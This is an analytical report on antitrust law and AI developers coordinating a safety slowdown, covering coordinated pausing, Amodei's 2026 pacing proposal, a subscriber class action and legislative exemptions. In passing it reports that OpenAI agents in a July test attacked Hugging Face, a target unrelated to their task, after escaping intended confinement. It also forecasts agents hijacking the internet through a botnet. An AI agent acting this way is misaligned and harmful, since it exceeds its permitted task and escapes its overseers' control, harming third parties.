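Developers in these models often prefer a common pace but cannot trust their rivals to keep to it. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who study AI governance, proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing, in which a failed safety test triggers the slowdown. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
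2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model gives useful help with designing a virus. A stops work on it. B, which is training a model of similar ability, has to stop too, even though B's model has not failed a test. C, whose models are much weaker, carries on. The scheme gives A less reason to hide the result, because B can't overtake it during the pause. But someone has to decide which models are similar, and B has a reason to argue that its model is not similar to A's.

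### Three versions and their legal risk

In the mildest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this because there is no agreement, but he also expects it to achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow.

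In the second version, developers sign a formal agreement with one another. This version is the riskiest because a court could treat their promise to hold back products as a naked restraint on output.

In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, so A and B have no contract with each other. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but B still has to stop when A's model fails. If each company signed only because it knew the other would, a court could infer an agreement between them, known as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

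Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. These features are firm commitments, a duty for developers to notify one another, a way to verify compliance and consequences for anyone who defects. A well-designed pause would therefore create direct written evidence of an agreement, which the plaintiffs in the egg litigation never found.

An agreement that is easy to prove can still be lawful, so the problem is most serious if courts apply the per se rule or reject safety as a defence, as they did in *Professional Engineers*. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause triggered by tests, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests another route, in which a professional body adopts an ethical rule against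 building unsafe AI. Such a rule could plausibly qualify for the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output. The paper claims only that lawyers could reasonably argue this, not that they would win. A coordinated pause would have trouble meeting the condition about output, because its purpose is to stop work.

Companies may not want to test in court whether a coordinated slowdown is legal. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

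### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm that they had. The proposal was milder than a pause, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei gives two reasons: AI now does so much of the work of building its successors that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

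His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
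3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei considers the evaluators essential for verifying any limit on the pace of AI development. By Felstead's reasoning, a plaintiff could later call the same evaluators as witnesses to an agreement.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as wanting the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, this waiver would protect companies while they discussed a limit but not when they adopted one.

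Amodei prefers regulation because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, and *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also says, in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay is far shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain.

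### What the other companies agreed to

The other companies' leaders replied to the September essay within hours, and a lawsuit now cites their wording as evidence of a conspiracy.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that his company had been discussing this for weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", according to his post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). In another post, he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

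Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that all three "endorsed variations" of the proposal.

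Altman made the clearest promise in these replies, which was about inspection rather than speed. Saying that the industry should slow down is expressing an opinion, and neither Altman nor Musk named a limit, a date or a penalty. Musk's prediction is even evidence against an agreement to slow research. His remark about withholding capabilities may be more awkward for the companies, since customers would notice a missing product sooner than slower research.

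### The class action

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown and that this would reduce the value of a subscription.

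The plaintiffs say, in language close to the *Professional Engineers* ruling, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling joint action a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

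The four companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, and there appears to be no ruling so far.

#### Whether there was an agreement

The Supreme Court has described even tacit collusion on prices, in which firms follow one another's moves without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI then feels less need to hurry, neither has broken section 1 of the Sherman Act. But companies can also make an agreement in public, so the openness of the posts is no defence.

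The plaintiffs rely mainly on the 12 September replies and on a July statement signed by senior staff at several AI companies. The table adds two other facts a court might consider.

| Evidence | Why it suggests an agreement | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Amodei's essay | Three rivals endorsed pacing within hours | Neither Altman nor Musk gave terms for a slowdown |
| OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators | It matched Anthropic's first step | It concerned inspection, not pace |
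| The July statement | It said competitive pressure kept companies from slowing down alone | It asked governments to act |
| Earlier safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | They gave the companies a chance to agree | They may not have covered pace |
| Amodei's request for a waiver | It shows that he wanted coordination | It suggests the companies had not yet agreed on limits |

The claim that the companies agreed to slow down looks weak on this evidence. Amodei's request for permission to hold talks would have been odd if the companies had already settled the matter. A complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel statements alone are not enough, so a judge could dismiss the case before the plaintiffs see any internal documents. If the case survives, a single email about release dates could matter more than all the public posts. The FTC can also act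 against an invitation to collude that nobody accepted, but customers cannot sue on that ground.

An agreement to admit evaluators would be easier to prove, but it is hard to see how inspections alone would harm subscribers.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused them a financial loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some training and slowed its broader development after the July attack, so a delay there may not have resulted from Amodei's essay. Damages could still be large. If an agreement reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, which the law would triple to $360 million. But to calculate that $1, the court would have to estimate which models the companies would otherwise have released, and when.

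#### Per se rule or rule of reason

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court must then decide how strictly to judge it. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A joint delay in releasing finished models fits the description of an output restriction, since it keeps a product from customers. A limit on research fits it less well, because companies could still sell as much of their existing services as they liked.

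Courts have little experience with agreements to slow AI research, and the American car makers settled the smog case before a court could rule. This inexperience favours the rule of reason for most versions of a coordinated slowdown, although the European Commission condemned the diesel agreement without measuring its effects.

Under the rule of reason, the companies could argue that customers want models they can trust and that common tests provide that assurance. This argument would justify common tests much better than a common pace of development, because each company can have its models tested and then take as long as it needs to fix them.

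### Whether the companies need a waiver

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said on 15 September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, these talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, since Lehane was describing existing talks and Amodei also wanted limits on pace.

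The same ambiguity affects what antitrust officials have said. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes three who doubt that the companies need special treatment:

- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contain no exemption for AI. On this view, the government can deal with unsafe AI without letting rivals coordinate.
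- Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. He adds that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so there is nothing to exempt.
- Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, thinks the existing framework leaves enough room for coordination on safety. He said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

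Kanter's first claim conflicts with the race models, in which a careful company loses to a less careful one. A company may be able to make its own model safe, but it cannot stop a rival from releasing a dangerous one. Khan would presumably answer that a regulator or a court can, but this is persuasive only if they can act before the harm occurs.

Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department reassured companies that share information about cyberattacks. Other antitrust experts made the same comparison when criticising Amodei's request, according to The Indian Express. But the statement concerns technical details such as the signature of an attack. As Mondaq points out, it does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. A meeting with Woodward would not bind private plaintiffs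 either.

None of these three statements is a clear assurance that rivals may agree on a maximum pace. "No waiver is necessary" can mean that the coordination Amodei wants is already legal, or that it should remain illegal because the useful part of it needs no waiver. A company that relied on the first meaning could unknowingly break the law.

It is also unclear how much protection the industry wants. Amodei called his waiver narrow, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Unlike a waiver limited to technical warnings, a broad exemption would solve the problem Felstead describes, but it could also protect a cartel.

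### Whether the companies want protection from competition

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected less to the legal argument than to companies requesting both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation can keep new companies out, while an exemption lets existing ones stop competing with each other. He called the combination "moat-digging" and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for it. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had described competition among developers of language models as "pretty ferocious" a month earlier, which suggests he thinks customers have a good deal to lose.

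Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that if AI is as important as its developers say, its rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Amodei's first step has attracted similar suspicion. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. If so, that is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, but inspections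 could still be useful.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve its lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a phrase that would probably help a plaintiff's lawyer before a jury.

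According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese state media presented the proposal as a response to Chinese competition, and China Daily remarked that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global". This criticism is partly correct, because Amodei does want to preserve the American lead. It also raises the problem of foreign rivals outside the agreement.

Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic accepted evaluators and delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi. A company that wanted only protection would probably ask for the opposite. However, thezvi also says that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, so the commitment may have been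 less of a sacrifice than it first seemed.

Motives are likely to be mixed, and they do not determine whether a slowdown is legal or necessary. An output restriction can be illegal despite good intentions, and a company that would profit from a slowdown may still be right that one is necessary.

### How great the danger is

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast, and adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the July test.

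The first objection seems fair, because the July attack doesn't imply any particular number of months. The second is weaker, because OpenAI meant to confine the agents even with those safeguards off and failed. A similar failure with more capable agents could plausibly do more harm.

Others disagree with Amodei in opposite directions. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX". thezvi considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate and says Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

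Rowley's position shows that someone can fear AI as much as Amodei does and still oppose a waiver. Whether to support one may depend more on how soon the danger arrives than on how large it is. If Amodei's forecast is right, a serious attack could come long before the courts decide what companies may agree to; the food manufacturers' egg case was still unfinished after 15 years. But if the danger is several years away, Congress has time to set a limit itself, and there is much less reason to let competitors choose one.

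## Legal tools for permitting or requiring cooperation on safety

Congress could limit AI development directly, but it and the antitrust agencies also have milder options. An agency can promise not to sue over certain kinds of cooperation. Congress can reduce the damages plaintiffs can recover, exempt the cooperation from antitrust law, or order companies to cooperate. These options differ most in how far they protect companies from private suits, which matters because customers, not the government, sued over the slowdown.

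Suppose developer A finds that its unreleased model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It sends the test and the result to developers B and C so that they can check their own models, and it leaves out prices, customers and release dates. A US court would probably judge this exchange under the rule of reason and find little wrong with it. If A, B and C instead agreed not to release any model with this ability for three months while they worked on safeguards, the court might condemn the agreement as an output restriction.

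### Promises from the antitrust agencies

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Under the guidelines' safe harbour, the agencies would normally not object to a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20% of any affected market. The safe harbour excluded agreements that are illegal per se, so it probably would not have protected the agreed delay, even among small companies.

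The agencies said the guidelines risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replies that the guidelines never gave anyone immunity and only described where the agencies were unlikely to sue. That is fair, but it also means the guidelines offered no protection against a customer's suit. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines, and in February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still debating whether they should.

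ICLE wants the agencies to restore the 20% threshold and add a higher threshold of 25% for joint research. It argues that research merits the higher threshold because rivals and customers share the benefits, so companies do too little of it on their own. A project that outgrew the threshold would keep its protection for two more years, so that its success would not immediately create a legal problem.

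These thresholds would do little for cooperation on AI safety. Five start-ups with 3% of the market each could pool their safety tests, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed 25% of any market for frontier models. A market-share limit makes sense for preventing higher prices, because small companies can't raise them, but cooperation against catastrophic risks is most useful among the companies with the most capable models, which tend to be the largest.

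ICLE also proposes a safe harbour for sharing data, with no limit on market share. An independent third party would have to run the exchange, combine the data or remove names, leave out current business information, and give everyone in the market access on equal terms. This might work for training data, but it is poorly suited to A's warning, because B and C need to know what one particular model can do, and nobody should send details about growing a virus to every company that asks.

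#### Business review letters

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the company's proposed conduct. In July 2020, the department told Avanci, which runs a joint licensing platform for 5G patents, that the platform was unlikely to harm competition. An important reason was that patent owners could still license separately. The letter does not bind customers or state attorneys general.

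According to Just Security, reviews often take months, which is too slow when companies need to cooperate urgently. The wait matters less for shared test results, because A, B and C could ask about a standing arrangement before any of them had a dangerous result to report. They could also ask in advance about a joint delay, but the department would then have to explain why an agreement to withhold products was not an output restriction.

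In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. Several mentioned review letters. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another warned that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

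That warning weakens the case for relying on guidance. The agencies can explain which exchanges of technical information they consider harmless, but they can't overrule the Supreme Court. If safety is no defence for an agreed delay, issuing a guideline would not create one, and a customer could still sue over the delay.

#### Sharing information about cyberattacks

In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the US antitrust agencies wrote that sharing technical details of attacks was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". This described only the agencies' views. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law and so gives companies a defence in court, including against private plaintiffs.

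The Act might cover a report that a model has found a way into a common operating system, but probably not a report that a model can help grow a virus, because that danger is biological. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research by AI developers, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The Act's future is also uncertain. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency were helping to delay a long-term renewal.

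### Why the research Act limits damages

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 for joint research, covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. A defendant can recover legal fees from a plaintiff whose claim was frivolous.

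According to Felstead, the Act's original supporters argued that the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. A limit on damages reduces that threat without removing it. Suppose a joint testing programme is worth $15 million to its members, who see a 10% chance that a court will find it caused rivals $100 million of unlawful harm. Under triple damages, their expected liability is $30 million and they drop the programme, but under actual damages it is $10 million and they go ahead. If the programme were mostly a way to exclude rivals, and the chance of losing were 50%, their expected liability under actual damages would be $50 million and they would still drop it. An exemption would let both programmes go ahead and leave injured rivals without compensation.

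A, B and C could probably use the Act for their shared test results, but not for the delay, because Felstead notes that the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce a risk, with narrow triggers, a time limit and a transparent process for review. This seems sensible, but replacing the per se rule with the rule of reason might not be enough. The engineers lost under the rule of reason, so Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit.

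#### Standards bodies

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop voluntary standards by consensus. To qualify, an organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part and stand to profit. A body in ASME's position could limit its liability to actual damages, while a company like M&M, which used its committee seat against a competitor, would still have to pay triple damages.

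This division puts most of the risk on the companies with a reason to abuse the process. It would not help the Frontier Model Forum much, because the Forum limits its membership and has no outsiders on its board. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might qualify if it gave smaller developers and users a real say.

### The Schiff–Banks exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July, would protect both invented cases. It would exempt companies that share information about an AI security risk in good faith, as well as agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. The bill therefore goes further than the waiver Amodei asked for, which, read literally, covered only conversations.

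The risks it covers include:

- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that escapes the control of the people responsible for it;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of these harms;
- theft or distillation by a hostile country in a way that seriously threatens national security.

Before starting a delay, companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the restriction. They don't need approval and don't have to wait for a reply. The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to ask a court to stop the companies.

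#### What companies would have to prove

Customers could still sue. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. If an executive at B had written that the delay would help keep subscription prices up, the exemption could fail, and customers could then recover triple damages.

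This protects the public from some sham agreements but makes the exemption least certain where companies are most likely to want it. A delay can raise profits even for companies that fear the virus, so an honest company might have to litigate for years to prove its purpose.

Companies that prove their purpose would have wide freedom to delay. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and a court would not weigh its cost to customers against the reduction in risk. The Attorney General could still obtain an injunction by showing that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall, perhaps because it let a less careful foreign developer take the lead. The bill has no similar exception for a delay that is merely far too long or expensive.

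The bill also appears to have a drafting gap. It states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but it doesn't repeat this for agreed delays. Price fixing would still be hard to present as a way of limiting a dangerous model, but a boycott might not be, since A, B and C could agree to deny a model to a particular customer and call this a limit on its use. A time limit, and publication of the notice once the danger had passed, would make such agreements easier to check without disclosing dangerous information, such as how to grow a virus.

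#### Earlier versions and current status

The exemption began as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Republican Bob Latta offered in June, required notice to the Attorney General and the FTC. Either could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The version that Schiff and Banks filed in July gave this power to the Attorney General alone. Their later bill dropped the power, which would give companies more certainty and the government less discretion. It also protects agreements to delay, whereas the amendments protected only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a delay.

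Accounts differ on whether the exemption ever entered the defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that on 13 July the Senate amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed it but not adopted it. *Senators sought AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year. Both could be right if the leaders negotiating the bill had accepted the text without a vote.

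On 23 July the sponsors introduced the exemption as a separate bill in both chambers. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as still in the Judiciary Committee. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that, in early December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill. The exemption was therefore not law, and it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include it. If the defence bill omits it and the separate bills don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

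### European rules on standards and research

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how the Commission applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. A standardisation agreement normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. An agreement that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission will examine its effects.

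A shared test of whether a model helps people grow viruses could meet these conditions, but a ban on releasing models that fail it could not, because companies would have to comply. Sending raw results to rivals is an exchange of information, which the guidelines cover separately. According to ICLE's summary, exchanging current, commercially sensitive information raises the most concern under the guidelines, while old or combined figures handled by an independent intermediary raise less. A's result is current and shows how capable its next model is, so A should probably share it through an intermediary and leave out anything B and C don't need.

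The R&D Block Exemption Regulation also exempts joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. The regulation is law, so national courts must apply it in private suits, while the guidelines bind only the Commission. The leading AI developers would have the same trouble with the threshold as in the United States. The regulation also generally does not cover limits on output or sales, so it is a poor basis for a delay.

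European law is nevertheless more open to an argument about safety. The Commission's guidelines on sustainability agreements let companies count benefits to society, provided that the customers harmed by the agreement are largely among those who benefit. If a delay reduces the risk of a dangerous virus, subscribers who wait three months for a better model benefit too, because they could also be infected. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability, and companies would still have to show that the delay was indispensable and left enough competition. The diesel decision suggests that the Commission would start out sceptical of any agreement to hold back technology.

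In a 2021 article, Hua and Belfield analyse cooperation between AI companies under EU competition law and look for ways to reconcile the two. The article predates the diesel decision and the current guidelines, so it is more useful for designing such cooperation than for predicting how the Commission would judge it today.

### Duties set by law

Companies that merely obey a statute, such as one of the state laws on hen cages, are not conspiring. If a statute orders companies A, B and C to have their models audited, each will do so because the law requires it, and none needs to know what the others have promised.

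*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier developers. It also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Under an earlier draft, the largest developers would have faced two outside audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). At the maximum, penalties would total $365 million a year, or 3.65% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, so most companies would find it cheaper to comply.

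The protection extends only to what the law requires. If the auditors' instructions were vague, and A and B agreed to read them in the least demanding way, they would have made an agreement of their own, which the law did not require. The European carmakers similarly broke the law by agreeing not to do better than the legal minimum. When a state delegates the job to an industry body, private companies acting under the state's authority are immune from federal antitrust law only if the state has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises them.

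Companies can still lobby for audit rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. Legislators could reduce this risk by scaling the duties to a model's capabilities and by keeping developers from choosing their own auditors. A federal law that overrides stricter state laws could also give the industry a single set of weak rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

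An audit alone does not delay a release. In June 2026, however, the federal government showed that it could hold back a model without any agreement between developers. It imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, then rescinded them by the end of the month. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. If a statute stated when an agency may delay a release, and for how long, such delays would be easier to predict and to challenge.

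### The two cases under each tool

| Tool | Whom it binds | Effect on private suits | Shared test results | Agreed release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 guidelines, now withdrawn | Nobody; they described the agencies' policy | None | Leading developers too large for the safe harbour | Probably outside the safe harbour |
| ICLE's proposed thresholds | Nobody; they would describe the agencies' policy | None | Would cover small developers only | Probably not covered |
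| Business review letter | Nobody; it states the Justice Department's current intention | None | Suitable if companies ask in advance | A favourable answer is unlikely |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Nobody; it describes the agencies' views | None | Covers cyberattacks, not viruses | Not covered |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Courts and agencies | Full defence | Covers cyberattacks, probably not viruses | Not covered |
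| Research and Production Act | Courts | Actual damages only, after notice | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Schiff–Banks bill, if passed | Courts and agencies | Full defence if companies prove their purpose | Covered | Covered after notice |
| EU Horizontal Guidelines | European Commission | None directly | Safer through an intermediary | Hard to justify |
| EU research exemption | Commission and national courts | Full defence | Leading developers probably too large | Generally excluded |
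| Statutory duty | Every company it covers | No agreement to sue over | Could require a report to a regulator | Could require the delay itself |

A, B and C could share their test results without waiting for Congress to act. They could set up a joint research venture, notify the agencies to limit the damages they might owe, and request a review letter to learn whether the Justice Department objected.

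No similar combination protects the delay. A can hold back its own model, but it can't lawfully agree with B and C that they will do the same. The closest substitute is for A to report the result to a regulator, which could then decide whether B and C must also wait. This would require no agreement among A, B and C, but the regulator would need technical staff who can judge the result quickly, as well as clear authority to stop a release. The dispute over the export controls suggests that Congress has not yet given any agency that authority.
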